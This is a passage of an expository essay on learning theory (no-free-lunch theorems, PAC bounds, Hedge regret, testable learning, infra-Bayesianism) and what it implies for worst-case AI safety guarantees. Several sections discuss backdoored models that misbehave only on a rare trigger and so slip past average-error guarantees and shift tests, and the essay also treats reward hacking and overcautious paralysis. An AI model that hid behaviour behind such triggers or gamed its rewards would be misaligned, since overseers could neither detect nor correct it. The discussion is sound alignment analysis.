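This theorem is a worst-case statement about tasks, while Wolpert's is an average-case one. Every learner does badly on some task, but the task depends on the learner. Another learner does that same task perfectly, for example one that ignores its data and always returns the right rule for it.

Neither theorem much restricts a learner's error on the tasks people care about. A learner could have an error of 1% on all of those tasks and still average one half across all tasks, provided it did slightly worse than chance on the vast number of others. The task it does worst on might be one that nobody would give it.

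The theorems also don't refute Christiano's standard, which covers only plausible worlds and doesn't require accurate predictions in all of them. They do support Rohin Shah's worry about circumstances developers haven't considered. If nothing connects those circumstances to the ones in training, good behaviour in training is no evidence of good behaviour in them. Christiano tries to supply that connection by appealing to what training tends to find.

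### Impossible or trivial

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, argued in a comment on Shlegeris's post *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* that the no-free-lunch theorem usually makes it impossible to solve a machine learning problem under worst-case assumptions. He was replying to a commenter who had praised the worst case as a simple thing to assume, second only to assuming that the problem never comes up. Steinhardt said this depends on the field. In machine learning, researchers can assume the worst about one part of the environment, but then they have to choose which part. He had tried something similar in a paper that made a few statistical assumptions and was otherwise worst-case. He said those few assumptions weren't reasonable and the method was far too brittle in practice.

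David Dalrymple (davidad) thought worst-case problems were trivially easy because brute-force search already attains the best possible worst case. In his view, researchers who want to make progress therefore have to judge average performance, which is harder. Another commenter said the choice between worst-case and average performance depends on the goal. This commenter said nobody can guarantee good predictions in the worst case, but low regret, meaning results nearly as good as the best option in a fixed comparison set, is a sensible aim. The commenter hoped that building a robot that doesn't deliberately murder its owner was a similarly sensible aim, though nobody yet knew whether it was feasible.

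A combination lock with 10,000 codes shows how davidad and Steinhardt can both be right. Any order that never repeats a code takes 10,000 tries in the worst case, so counting up from 0000 is as good as any other order, which is davidad's point. But if the lock's owner needs it open within 100 tries, no order can guarantee that, which is Steinhardt's point.

Learning works in much the same way. Whatever the newcomer guesses about the two untasted kinds of papaya, one of the four completions makes both guesses wrong, so every fixed pair of guesses has a worst-case error of 1. Tossing a coin for each kind lowers the worst-case expected error to 1/2. No learner can do better, because every learner's expected error averages 1/2 over the four completions, and its worst case can't be below its average. Tossing a coin is therefore optimal in the worst case, even though it is useless for predicting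 how the untasted papayas taste.

The third commenter's goal is for the newcomer to do almost as well, over many papayas, as the better of two rules, "soft ones are tasty" and "brown ones are tasty". She can achieve this whatever the papayas are like. But if both rules are wrong half the time, she may be wrong about half the time too.

Steinhardt and davidad soon settled most of their disagreement. In a reply collected in *All of jsteinhardt's Comments + Replies*, Steinhardt said that people care about finding an acceptable solution, and that the solution with the best worst case will usually be "unacceptably bad". davidad agreed. He added that finding the best worst case is usually easier than finding the best average, but that reaching an acceptable worst case is harder and, in machine learning, typically impossible. Part of his reason was that a candidate's worst-case score depends only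 on its worst input, while its average depends on nearly every input.

The no-free-lunch theorems rule out low prediction error on every conceivable task. They don't rule out low regret, and they don't settle the question about the robot. Anyone who claims that worst-case guarantees are impossible in machine learning should therefore say which loss they mean and how much of it they would accept.

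### Where the assumption enters

Learning does work in practice, so real tasks can't be a uniform sample of all possible ones. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, says that he never meant to advocate a uniform distribution. He uses it as a tool for proving results about other distributions. His basic formula for learning, in a simplified form, is

expected accuracy = Σ P(f) × a(f),

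where the sum runs over all target functions f, P(f) is the probability of f given the training data, and a(f) is the learner's accuracy if f is the true one. P describes the world and a describes the learner. A learner does well to the extent that the two match.

In the papaya table, the learner's accuracies are 1/2, 1, 0 and 1/2. If the four completions have probabilities 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, its expected accuracy is 0.8. A learner that makes the opposite guesses scores 0.2 under the same non-uniform distribution. This illustrates Wolpert's warning that showing the world isn't uniform doesn't by itself justify any particular algorithm. Justifying one also requires an argument that the actual distribution favors it.

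Wolpert's most striking example is cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between learning algorithms. A researcher holds back part of the data, trains each candidate on the rest, and picks the one that does best on the held-out part. Anti-cross-validation picks the one that does worst. By Wolpert's theorem, the two methods have equal error on unseen inputs when every target function counts equally. He admits that it is hard to construct cases where anti-cross-validation wins, and hard to imagine a scientist choosing it. He argues that this preference relies on an assumption about P(f) that nobody has managed to write down.

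Wolpert makes a similar complaint about theorems that appear to favour one algorithm whatever the target function. These theorems typically hold the target fixed and average over possible data sets, whereas a researcher has one known data set and an unknown target. Wolpert argues that applying such a theorem to the researcher's situation requires an assumption about P(f), the probability distribution over targets, however large the set of inputs is.

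Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the uniform distribution is a poor basis for calling all algorithms equivalent, because assuming it means assuming that learning is impossible. If every target function is equally likely, the label of each unseen input is an independent coin toss, and no amount of data can help predict it. They accept the weaker conclusion that any fixed procedure for getting from data to predictions must favour some predictions over others, so none can suit every situation.

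Sterkenburg and Grünwald deny that this leaves standard methods without a justification. Many of these methods take two inputs, the data and a hypothesis class that the user chooses. (Sterkenburg and Grünwald call the class a "model", in the statistician's sense.) It is reasonable to ask such a method to do as well as possible relative to the class it is given, though not to do well in every possible world. Choosing the rule with the lowest training error meets this standard, while choosing the one with the highest does not. They defend cross-validation against anti-cross-validation in the same way.

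The no-free-lunch theorems have been compared with David Hume's question of what could justify inferring the future from the past. One reply is that no general principle about the world could justify it, and that each inference has to rest on knowledge specific to its subject. In machine learning, such knowledge enters through the choice of hypothesis class.

The two sides mostly disagree about what they are evaluating. Wolpert imagines a scientist with a fixed set of favourite algorithms, so that the whole procedure is a function from data to predictions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald evaluate a general method before anyone has chosen its hypothesis class. I find their version more useful for comparing methods, since engineers do choose a hypothesis class and can change it. But it still relies on the assumption that the class contains a good rule. If smell determines which papayas are tasty,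 the best rule about colour and softness may still be bad, and a guarantee relative to that class won't show that.

### Simple data and simple networks

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that the real-world P(f) matches the bias of neural networks, because real tasks tend to be simple and neural networks are biased toward simple solutions.

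The Kolmogorov complexity of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and simpler data has lower complexity. A very short program can output a million alternating labels, but almost certainly no such program exists for the results of a million coin tosses, because there are far fewer short programs than possible sequences. At most a fraction 2¹⁻ᵏ of all strings of a given length have a program at least k bits shorter than the string. With k = 20, that is fewer than one in 500,000. Wolpert's uniform average therefore consists almost entirely of tasks with no pattern to find.

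Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, but compressing a data set gives an upper limit on it. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks as compressors. The more probability a network gives to the right label, the fewer bits it takes to record that label. If a network gives probability 0.9 to each of a million correct yes-or-no labels, recording them takes about 152,000 bits instead of a million. The network must also be stored, and if it compresses to 100,000 bits, the total is about 252,000, far less than a random list of labels would need.

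The researchers used small networks to compress the labels in several tables of data from OpenML, a public collection, and image networks to compress the labels in two sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They could compress the labels substantially for most of the tables and both photograph sets. For the photographs, they could rule out with extremely high confidence that the labels were uniformly random.

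They also proved a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. Suppose n data points have uniformly random labels from C classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p satisfies

CE(p) ≥ ln C − (ln 2 / n) × (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log(1/δ) + c).

CE(p) is the classifier's average loss on the data, measured by how little probability it gives to the correct labels. K(p) is the classifier's complexity in bits, and c is a small constant. Giving all C classes equal probability results in a loss of ln C. With two classes, a billion random labels and a classifier of a million bits, the loss can fall from 0.693 to about 0.692 at best, so the classifier can't fit even the data it has seen, let alone predict new labels.

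To test whether networks share the preference for simplicity, Goldblum and colleagues took tables on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on links, turned each row into a picture with one pixel per column, and trained networks designed for photographs on the pictures. They then calculated an upper bound on each network's true error from its training error and compressed size. For example, if a network compresses to 10,000 bits and has a million training examples, this kind of bound limits its true error, with 95% confidence, to at most about 6 percentage points above its training error. The bounds accounted for most of the networks' performance on test data, although the pictures had no spatial structure for an image network to exploit.

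Another test used GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and simple languages for generating number sequences, in which a sequence's complexity can be measured directly. GPT-3 was exponentially more likely to produce simple sequences than complex ones, and larger versions had a stronger preference. Untrained language models with random weights also preferred continuations that made the whole sequence simple, so the preference doesn't come only from the training data.

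This is good evidence that Wolpert's uniform average is the wrong guide to ordinary machine learning. It shows that real tasks aren't uniformly distributed, and it also describes the learner's side of the match between learner and task. However, people mostly collect and publish data sets when they expect to find a pattern, so public collections may overstate how simple tasks are in general.

The evidence is less informative about worst cases. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish tasks on which a learner generalises badly from individual inputs on which a trained model fails, and their experiments address only the tasks. A simple rule also may not be the one the developers wanted, as the argument over counting deceptive models showed.

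### Rules of the form "never do X"

The third commenter's robot only has to avoid one terrible act, not predict everything correctly. Suppose a robot decides which of four kinds of papaya to serve, and any of them may be poisonous. Its loss is 1 if it serves a poisonous papaya and 0 otherwise. A robot that never serves papayas has zero loss under all 16 ways of labelling the four kinds, while one that serves every papaya has an average loss of 1/2. Neither Wolpert's theorem nor the textbook theorem applies, because wrongly refusing a papaya adds no loss.

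Without assumptions, a robot that must never serve a poisonous papaya can be useful only in cases it already knows about. Suppose it knows that one kind is safe and another is poisonous, but has no information about two other kinds. It can keep serving the safe kind. If any labelling of the untested kinds is possible, each of them is poisonous in two of the four possible labellings. The robot must therefore refuse both, however many safe papayas that wastes.

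davidad considers this the main danger for his own research agenda, in which an AI's plans would have to come with a proof that they meet a formal specification. In *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, he writes that the most likely failure is an AI that "does nothing". He thinks people could specify some valuable tasks without causing this paralysis. His example is robots that install solar panels without harming animals or irreversibly affecting existing structures, and that talk to people only from a highly structured script. Joe Collman, replying to him, doubts that a system can be free to help in ways nobody had considered and also be unable to cause harm. He accepts that restricting some simple property severely enough might guarantee safety, but would then expect the system to do nothing useful.

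Christiano's requirement that a method be competitive rules out a robot that refuses every task. In some jobs, refusing is also unsafe. A driverless car that stops dead on a motorway can cause a crash, so driving has no trivial safe solution.

Developers have an advantage over the newcomer, who can't learn how a papaya tastes without tasting it. They can run a finished model on any input they like, or try to prove from its weights what it will do. Le and Cao's verifier proved what a model would do on images close to a given one, without assuming anything about how often each image occurs. The no-free-lunch theorems don't limit such proofs, because the program that determines the model's output is already known. The theorems become relevant when people have to judge whether that output is harmful using only labelled examples of harm. "Never send data to an outside server" is therefore a much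 better candidate for a worst-case guarantee than "never do anything people would regret".

### A no-free-lunch result for alignment

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (AAAI-26), Nayebi (2026) presents what he calls a no-free-lunch principle for alignment. He treats alignment as a problem of reaching agreement among N agents, some human and some AI, on M objectives, such as honesty or privacy. Each objective assigns a score between 0 and 1 to every possible state of its task. The agents start with different beliefs about which state they are in, and exchange messages until, with probability above 1 − δ, every pair of agents has expected scores within ε of each other on every objective.

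Nayebi proves that for some objectives and starting beliefs, any way of communicating needs at least on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this figure, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Greater intelligence or computing power doesn't help, because the limit is on how much information the agents have to exchange. He concludes that encoding all human values is intractable, and that people should agree on a short list of objectives.

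The conclusion is stronger than this bound alone supports. With 100 objectives, 10 agents and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 66,000 bits, ignoring an unknown constant factor. That is roughly 8 kilobytes, a tiny amount of data for a computer but a lot of yes-or-no questions for a person. The amount of communication becomes impractical if the number of objectives is enormous, for instance if every state of the world needs its own. Whether human values require that many objectives is an empirical question outside the theorem's scope.

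One commenter on Nayebi's work suggested that a model could easily learn most of the information from its pretraining data, and would then need only enough further information to identify the right values. Nayebi answered that the bound includes all the bits, regardless of the stage at which developers supply them. The commenter agreed, but pointed out that some bits are much easier to supply than others.

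A more restrictive theorem in the same paper gives a larger cost. It covers agents who first work out a shared set of starting beliefs by a particular method, and whose messages each shift the probabilities only by a limited amount. In the worst case, these agents need on the order of

M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε))

bits, where D is the smallest number of states in any task and ν measures how far apart the agents' beliefs are at the start. If 100 yes-or-no features describe a state, D is 2¹⁰⁰, and no real system could exchange that much information. The assumption about starting beliefs makes a great difference. An earlier version of the work, Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, cites a result by Scott Aaronson for two agents who share their starting beliefs. They need on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, however many states there are. With δ and ε both at 0.1, that is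 about 1,000.

These results resemble the textbook theorem more than Wolpert's, because they prove that hard cases exist without averaging over all cases or showing that every method is equally good. But they are about the amount of communication needed, while the older theorems are about error. In the textbook theorem, each learner has its own bad task, which some other learner performs perfectly, whereas Nayebi's hard case requires a lot of communication under every method his theorem covers. That case can still be solved, since he gives an algorithm that always reaches agreement after a number of messages that grows in proportion to D.

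Agreement also doesn't guarantee correctness, since Nayebi's agents could all converge on a mistaken view of what is good for people. In his basic setting, no agent deliberately misreports its beliefs, so the bounds describe how many resources alignment can require when everyone cooperates. They neither rule out a method that prevents strategic deception nor show that one exists.

The paper's claim about reward hacking, in which an AI exploits flaws in how people score it, is closer to the original theorems about learning because the problem also lies in cases nobody has seen. Nayebi argues that when a task has very many states and the agents can sample only some of them, they will miss rare states with high losses, so some reward hacking is inevitable. He advises concentrating tests on the states where a failure would be most dangerous, rather than trying to cover all states evenly. That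 requires knowing roughly which states those are, which is again an assumption about the task.

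## What learning theory assumes and what it leaves to the worst case

The best-known guarantee in learning theory is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. It avoids the no-free-lunch theorems by covering only tasks whose correct rule belongs to a hypothesis class fixed in advance. It combines a worst case, an average and a high probability, so it shows which kinds of guarantee researchers can prove and what they have to assume.

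### The PAC guarantee, clause by clause

Suppose a learner A receives a sample S of m labelled examples and returns the model A(S). Let R(A(S), p) be that model's true error when inputs come from distribution p. As Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David define it, a class H is PAC learnable if some learner has, for every tolerated error ε and failure probability δ, a sample size m that is large enough for the following to hold:

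for every distribution p and every target function f in H, Pr_S[R(A(S), p) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

The words "for every" make this a worst-case guarantee over distributions and targets. The newcomer tasting papayas doesn't need to know how common soft ones are. Even if an opponent who knew her algorithm chose the hardest mix of papayas and the hardest rule in the class, the same sample size m would be enough.

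The guarantee bounds only the average error over inputs, so an error of 1% can fall on any 1% of inputs, including the most dangerous ones. It holds only with high probability over training samples, because an unlucky sample can mislead any learner.

Neither ε nor δ can be zero. Shalev-Shwartz's *Introduction to Machine Learning (67577) Lecture 2* shows this with a world of two inputs, one of them rare. If the rare input has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in each draw, a sample of 2,078 examples will miss it 81% of the time, and the learner will have to guess its label. There is also a tiny chance that the sample consists of one example repeated, so no learner can achieve even a small error with certainty.

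The guarantee also requires that the training examples be drawn independently from p, the same distribution that the test inputs come from. This assumption is probably the one that fails most often in practice. An exercise in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook shows that if each training example comes from a different distribution, a similar bound still holds, but for the average of those distributions. If the newcomer visits a different market every day, the bound applies to the average of the markets she has visited and doesn't cover the one she visits tomorrow.

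### How many examples a finite class needs

Suppose a class contains 2²⁰ rules, about a million, and one of them labels every papaya correctly. The learner returns any rule that fits all its examples. How many examples does it need?

Call a rule bad if its true error is above ε. A bad rule labels a randomly drawn papaya correctly with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). The class contains at most |H| bad rules, where |H| is its size. The chance that at least one of them fits every example can't exceed the sum of their individual chances, so it is at most

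|H| × e^(−εm).

This falls to δ or below once

m ≥ ln(|H|/δ) / ε.

For 2²⁰ rules, an error of 0.01 and a failure probability of 0.001, the formula gives 2,078 examples. Any particular bad rule then has less than one chance in a billion of fitting them all, so the chance that at least one bad rule among the million or so in the class fits them all is below 0.001. Doubling the size of the class adds only about 69 examples, because the number of examples grows with the logarithm of the size.

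This argument covers all the bad rules at once, so the result holds for whichever fitting rule training returns, even if an opponent picks it. That is close in form to the guarantee Christiano wants.

A PAC guarantee wouldn't exclude a deceptive model. Suppose a model behaves well except on a trigger that appears once in a million draws. Its true error is 0.0001%, far below the tolerated 1%, so it is an excellent model by the PAC standard. The guarantee allows this because it limits only the average error over inputs, and extending it to more models would not change that.

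Most real tasks have no perfect rule. For example, two papayas of the same colour and softness can taste different. For these tasks, theorists use agnostic PAC learning, which requires only that the returned rule's true error be within ε of the lowest true error in the class. One mistake no longer disqualifies a rule, so the learner has to estimate how often each rule is wrong.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits how far those estimates can stray. For any one rule, the training error differs from the true error by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2e^(−mε²/2). Adding this up over the class gives

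m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / ε².

With the same numbers as before, that is about 429,000 examples, roughly 200 times as many. If every estimate is within ε/2 of the truth, the rule with the lowest training error is at most ε worse than the best rule, because its error may be underestimated by up to ε/2 and the best rule's error overestimated by up to ε/2.

Even with the extra examples, the guarantee is weaker. If the best rule in the class is wrong 30% of the time, the guarantee allows the learner's rule to be wrong 31% of the time.

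For large networks, the formula gives an impractically large sample size. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David note that a class with d adjustable numbers, each stored in 64 bits, contains at most 2^(64d) functions. For a billion weights and ε = 0.01, that means roughly 10¹⁵ examples. That many examples are sufficient, but networks often generalise from far fewer. Goldblum and colleagues obtained much more informative bounds by counting the bits in a compressed network instead of its raw weights.

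### Infinite classes and VC dimension

Counting the rules in a class doesn't help when the class is infinite. One such class contains every rule of the form "tasty if softer than a", where a can be any number. A single papaya can be labeled tasty or not tasty, depending on a. But if two papayas differ in softness, no rule in the class labels the firmer one tasty and the softer one not tasty.

The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For these threshold rules it is 1. For rules of the form "tasty if the softness lies between these two values", it is 2, because no such rule can label the softest and firmest of three papayas tasty and the middle one not tasty.

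Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that a learner can find a good threshold from ln(2/δ)/ε examples if some threshold is perfect. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, that is 761 examples, which is fewer than the bound for a class of a million rules, even though there are infinitely many thresholds. The learner needs only one example from the 1% of probability just below the true threshold and one from the 1% just above it.

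More generally, the guarantee depends on how many different labellings a class can produce. Threshold rules can label 20 papayas of different softness in only 21 ways, out of about a million possible. For a class of VC dimension d, the number of labellings of m inputs eventually grows no faster than a constant times mᵈ, far more slowly than the 2ᵐ possible labellings. A more careful version of the argument for finite classes then works, using the number of labellings in place of the number of rules.

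For yes-or-no labels, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. If the dimension is infinite, then however many examples the learner gets, the class can label some set of twice as many inputs in every possible way, so the textbook no-free-lunch argument rules out PAC learning.

The number of adjustable parameters is not a reliable substitute for VC dimension. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a class of rules that label x by whether sin(θx) is positive. The class has one parameter, θ, but infinite VC dimension, because adjusting the wave's frequency can produce any pattern of labels on a suitably chosen set of points, however large the set.

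### Learning without a distribution

Online learning assumes no input distribution. The learner sees one case at a time, makes a prediction, and then learns the right answer. In *How to Use Expert Advice*, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1997) make no assumption about the source of the answers, so an opponent could choose them.

True error has no meaning without probabilities, so Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi measure the loss a learner accumulates over many rounds in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*. They judge whether that loss is large by comparing it with a baseline, usually the losses of a fixed set of prediction rules called experts.

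Suppose there are 16 experts and one of them is never wrong. The learner can follow the majority and discard every expert that makes a mistake. Each time the majority is wrong, the learner discards at least half of the remaining experts, so it makes at most four mistakes, however long the sequence is and whoever chose it.

If every expert is sometimes wrong, this method eventually discards them all. The Hedge algorithm reduces their influence instead. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives a version in which every expert starts with a weight of 1. In each round, the learner follows one expert picked at random, with probability proportional to its weight. The learner then multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−ηℓ), where ℓ is that expert's loss in the round, between 0 and 1. The parameter η controls how quickly the weights change.

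Hedge's guarantee depends on the random choice. Suppose one expert always predicts "tasty" and another always predicts "not tasty". An opponent who can foresee the learner's answer can make it wrong in every round, yet one of the two experts will be right in at least half of the rounds. The guarantee therefore lets the opponent know the algorithm and everything that has happened so far, but not the next random choice.

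Regret is the learner's total expected loss, L, minus the total loss of the best single expert, L*. Freund and Schapire proved a bound for Hedge, which *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) gives as

L − L* ≤ √((T/2) × ln K)

for T rounds and K experts. With 16 experts and 10,000 rounds, regret is at most about 118. If the best expert makes 500 mistakes, Hedge's expected number of mistakes is at most 618.

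The proof follows the total weight of all the experts. It starts at K and must end no lower than e^(−ηL*), the final weight of the best expert. In each round it also falls to at most e^(−ηq + η²/8) times its previous value, where q is the learner's expected loss in that round. Putting these facts together over T rounds gives

e^(−ηL*) ≤ K × e^(−ηL + η²T/8), and so L − L* ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/8.

Setting η to about 0.047 makes the two terms equal, at roughly 59 each. When the learner has a large loss, experts with a lot of weight did badly, and their weight drops quickly, so the learner can't keep having large losses unless the best expert does too.

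Other analyses give different constants. A simpler proof in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives √(2T ln K), or about 235 here. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) explains that no algorithm can improve on the growth rate of √(T ln K) in the worst case. That rate is often pessimistic. On easier sequences, the regret of a learner that follows whichever expert has done best so far may stop growing, but the learner isn't protected against an opponent.

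### Low regret and a single disaster

One commenter in the no-free-lunch debate hoped for a worst-case guarantee that a robot won't murder its owner, but a regret bound alone doesn't provide one.

Suppose 16 experts advise a robot on whether to serve each of 10,000 papayas. In round 6,000, all 16 recommend serving a papaya that turns out to be poisonous. The robot serves it and somebody dies. Its regret for that round is zero, because every expert made the same mistake.

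If the best expert would have refused, the fatal round adds at most 1 to the regret, so a bound of 118 allows more than a hundred such rounds.

Assigning a higher loss to the disaster doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an ordinary mistake has a loss of 1 and a poisoning has a loss of 10,000. The bound assumes losses between 0 and 1, so it has to be multiplied by 10,000. Regret can then be as high as about 1.18 million, which is still the loss from about 118 poisonings.

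A stronger assumption does give a guarantee for every round. Suppose one of the 16 experts is always right, and the robot serves a papaya only if every remaining expert calls it safe. The robot can never serve a poisonous papaya, because the perfect expert would call it poisonous. If the robot later learns that a papaya it refused was safe, it can discard at least one expert that was wrong, so it refuses at most 15 safe papayas.

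With 2²⁰ experts, the same method could refuse more than a million safe papayas before it stopped making that mistake. Someone must also test the papayas it refuses, or it may repeat the same needless refusals forever. Still, the method avoids the paralysis that davidad feared, at least when the list of experts is short. This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that one expert is perfect, and nobody knows how to write a list that is certain to include a perfect expert for a rule like "never do anything people would regret".

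### Estimating errors without labels

PAC learning makes a strong assumption about where data come from, while online learning makes none and gives weaker guarantees. Steinhardt's partial specification lies between them. The researcher states a few facts about the data and allows everything else to be as bad as possible.

Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, estimate how often a model errs on a new distribution without any labels from it. This is impossible with no assumptions, because the missing labels could be anything. They assume that each input splits into three parts, or views, which are independent once the correct label is known. They also assume that the model's loss is a sum of one term for each view, plus a term that doesn't depend on the label. They don't require the new inputs to resemble the training data.

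A simplified case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose three tests predict whether a papaya is tasty, one from its colour, one from its softness and one from its smell. Each test is equally accurate on tasty and untasty papayas, and their errors are independent. If two tests have accuracies a and b, they agree with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives (2a − 1)(2b − 1). Nobody has tasted the new papayas, but the newcomer can see how often the tests agree:

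| Pair of tests | Agreement | Twice the agreement, minus 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and softness | 74% | 0.48 |
| Colour and smell | 66% | 0.32 |
| Softness and smell | 62% | 0.24 |

For colour, (2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. So 2a − 1 is 0.8, and the colour test is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for softness and 70% for smell.

However, −0.8 is also a square root of 0.64. The same agreement rates would appear if the tests were right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. Steinhardt and Liang point out that no method could detect swapped labels from unlabelled data, so they have to assume that the model is at least matched to the right labels on average.

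Their actual method also handles more than two labels and losses that do more than count a prediction as right or wrong. The number of unlabelled inputs it needs grows with the number of labels but doesn't depend on the model's parameter count. It needs more data when the views carry little information about the label, and no amount is enough if they carry none.

Steinhardt and Liang trained a classifier of handwritten digits and tested it on images they had dimmed by varying amounts. The method estimated the model's loss accurately even under heavy dimming, but they had built the images to satisfy its assumption that the views are independent. For each image, they chose a digit, randomly selected three pictures of it, and took every third pixel from each. The experiment shows that the method works when the assumption holds, but gives little reason to expect it to hold in ordinary photographs.

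Small violations of independence can distort the accuracy estimates. Suppose the colour and softness tests are wrong together on 5% of papayas, instead of the 2% that independence implies. They then agree 80% of the time, and the calculation gives the colour test an accuracy of about 95% when it is really 90%. No one could detect this error from the three agreement rates alone.

Steinhardt and Liang called the three-view assumption the most restrictive part of their framework and asked whether a weaker form of independence might be enough. Steinhardt later judged the method far too brittle in practice. Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2021) studied related methods that infer labels from several weaker sources. They proved that using only unlabelled data adds a bias when the assumed structure is wrong, and found a correction that removes the bias in certain cases. Partial specification can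 require much less than PAC learning does, but its requirements may be hard to verify.

### Checking the assumption first

If an assumption might be false, a learner could test it before relying on it. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, pair each learner with a tester that examines the data and either accepts or rejects. For any distribution, it must be unlikely that the tester accepts and the learner then fails to meet its guarantee. A tester that always rejected would meet this condition, so they also require that the tester usually accept when the assumption is true.

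A halfspace is a rule that multiplies each of an input's features by a weight, adds the results, and answers "yes" if the total passes a threshold. When no halfspace classifies every input correctly, known algorithms for finding a nearly optimal one are fast only if the inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as the normal distribution.

Testing for that distribution directly is infeasible. No finite number of examples can confirm that data are close to normal in the strictest sense. Even for 100 yes-or-no features, checking that all combinations are equally likely takes on the order of 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) examples, or more if the check has to be precise.

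Rubinfeld and Vasilyan avoid this by testing only what the learner needs. Their tester computes moments, which are averages of single features and of products of a few features, and compares them with the values for a normal distribution. With 100 features, there are about 4.6 million moments for products of up to four features. Data that aren't normal can pass this test, but Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that the learner still works on any data that pass, because simple polynomials can approximate every halfspace well when enough moments match.

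For some other classes, a check of this kind takes far more time than the learning. One example is the class of monotone functions, in which changing a feature from "no" to "yes" never changes the answer from "yes" to "no". With n features, a known learner takes time that grows roughly as 2 to the power √n, but any tester and learner together need time that grows exponentially in n. If n is 100, the exponents are about 10 and 100, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

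A successful test still concerns only the distribution that supplied the data. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) extends the idea to a learner that has labelled examples from one distribution and unlabelled inputs from another. The learner may reject, but if it accepts, its model must, with high probability, have low error on the new distribution, whatever that distribution is. The learner must also usually accept if the inputs haven't shifted.

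A softness threshold illustrates one of their techniques. Suppose that in the training data every papaya with softness above 0.62 was tasty and every papaya with softness below 0.58 was not. Any threshold between these values fits the data, and the fitting thresholds disagree only about papayas in the gap. The newcomer can measure the softness of papayas on the next island without tasting them. If only 1% fall in the gap, any fitting threshold will be right about at least 99% of the papayas she measured. If half fall in the gap, she should reject.

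With many features, this technique alone can need exponentially many examples. For halfspaces that don't have to pass through the centre of the data, Klivans and colleagues combine it with a comparison of moments. They also show that learning monotone functions with this kind of check takes exponential time.

The example works only if the same threshold is correct on both islands. Klivans and colleagues measure departures from this with λ, the smallest total of training error and new error that any one rule in the class can achieve. They prove that a learner's error must in general grow in proportion to λ. If the papayas are the same but people on the next island have exactly the opposite taste, every rule that is wrong a fraction e of the time on one island is wrong a fraction 1 − e of the time on the other, so λ is 1 and the guarantee puts no limit on the error. The test would still accept,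 because the papayas look no different.

Even when λ is zero, acceptance bounds only the average error. A sample of 10,000 new inputs will probably not contain a trigger that appears once in a million inputs, so the test gives no protection against a model that misbehaves only on that trigger. Testable learning is still useful because the learner can detect some harmful shifts and decline to return a model, whereas a PAC learner whose inputs have shifted returns one without warning.

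### Preparing for a set of distributions

When a question can't be answered from the available data, checking doesn't help, but a learner can consider several distributions and prepare for the worst of them. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed a theory along these lines, called infra-Bayesianism.

An ordinary Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each of its hypotheses, and each hypothesis gives the probability of every possible observation. Standard guarantees assume that one of the hypotheses is true, which is hard to believe when the world is much more complicated than the learner. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave some probabilities unspecified. For example, it might specify that 80% of papayas at the morning market are tasty but leave the percentage at the evening market open. Mathematically, it is the set of all distributions that fit this description.

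The learner then chooses the action a with the best worst-case expected payoff,

max over a of the minimum, over p in P(a), of E_p[payoff],

where P(a) is the set of distributions that could follow from action a. Suppose the newcomer can buy from either of two orchards. Between 50% and 90% of the first orchard's papayas are tasty, and between 60% and 65% of the second's. The worst cases are 50% and 60%, so this rule picks the second orchard. A Bayesian who considered every figure in each range equally likely would expect 70% from the first orchard and choose that one.

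The size of the set matters, as it did for the ambiguity sets of Kuhn and colleagues. If the newcomer allowed any figure from 0% to 100% for both orchards, both worst cases would be 0% and she could not use the rule to choose between them.

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) consider a learner that must find out from experience which of many such hypotheses to use. Each hypothesis links every decision to a convex set of distributions, which is a set that contains every mixture of its members. In each round, nature can choose any distribution in the set and can base the choice on everything that has happened so far, so an opponent can control whatever the hypothesis leaves open.

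Regret here is how far the learner's results fall short of the best payoff that the true hypothesis guarantees. If the newcomer's figures for the orchards are correct, she is aiming for about 60% tasty papayas over many purchases, even if the first orchard is having a wonderful season. Appel and Kosoy's upper and lower bounds on regret don't match exactly, but they are close enough to determine which problems a learner can learn at a power-law rate. Their results improve on earlier bounds in two special cases but don't cover how much computation the learner would need.

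The theory still assumes that one of the hypotheses is true, but a hypothesis that leaves most things unspecified is much easier to believe than a complete description of the world. The payoff also has to measure what people care about. The rule still averages within each distribution, so a one-in-a-million catastrophe affects the decision only in proportion to its probability and severity.

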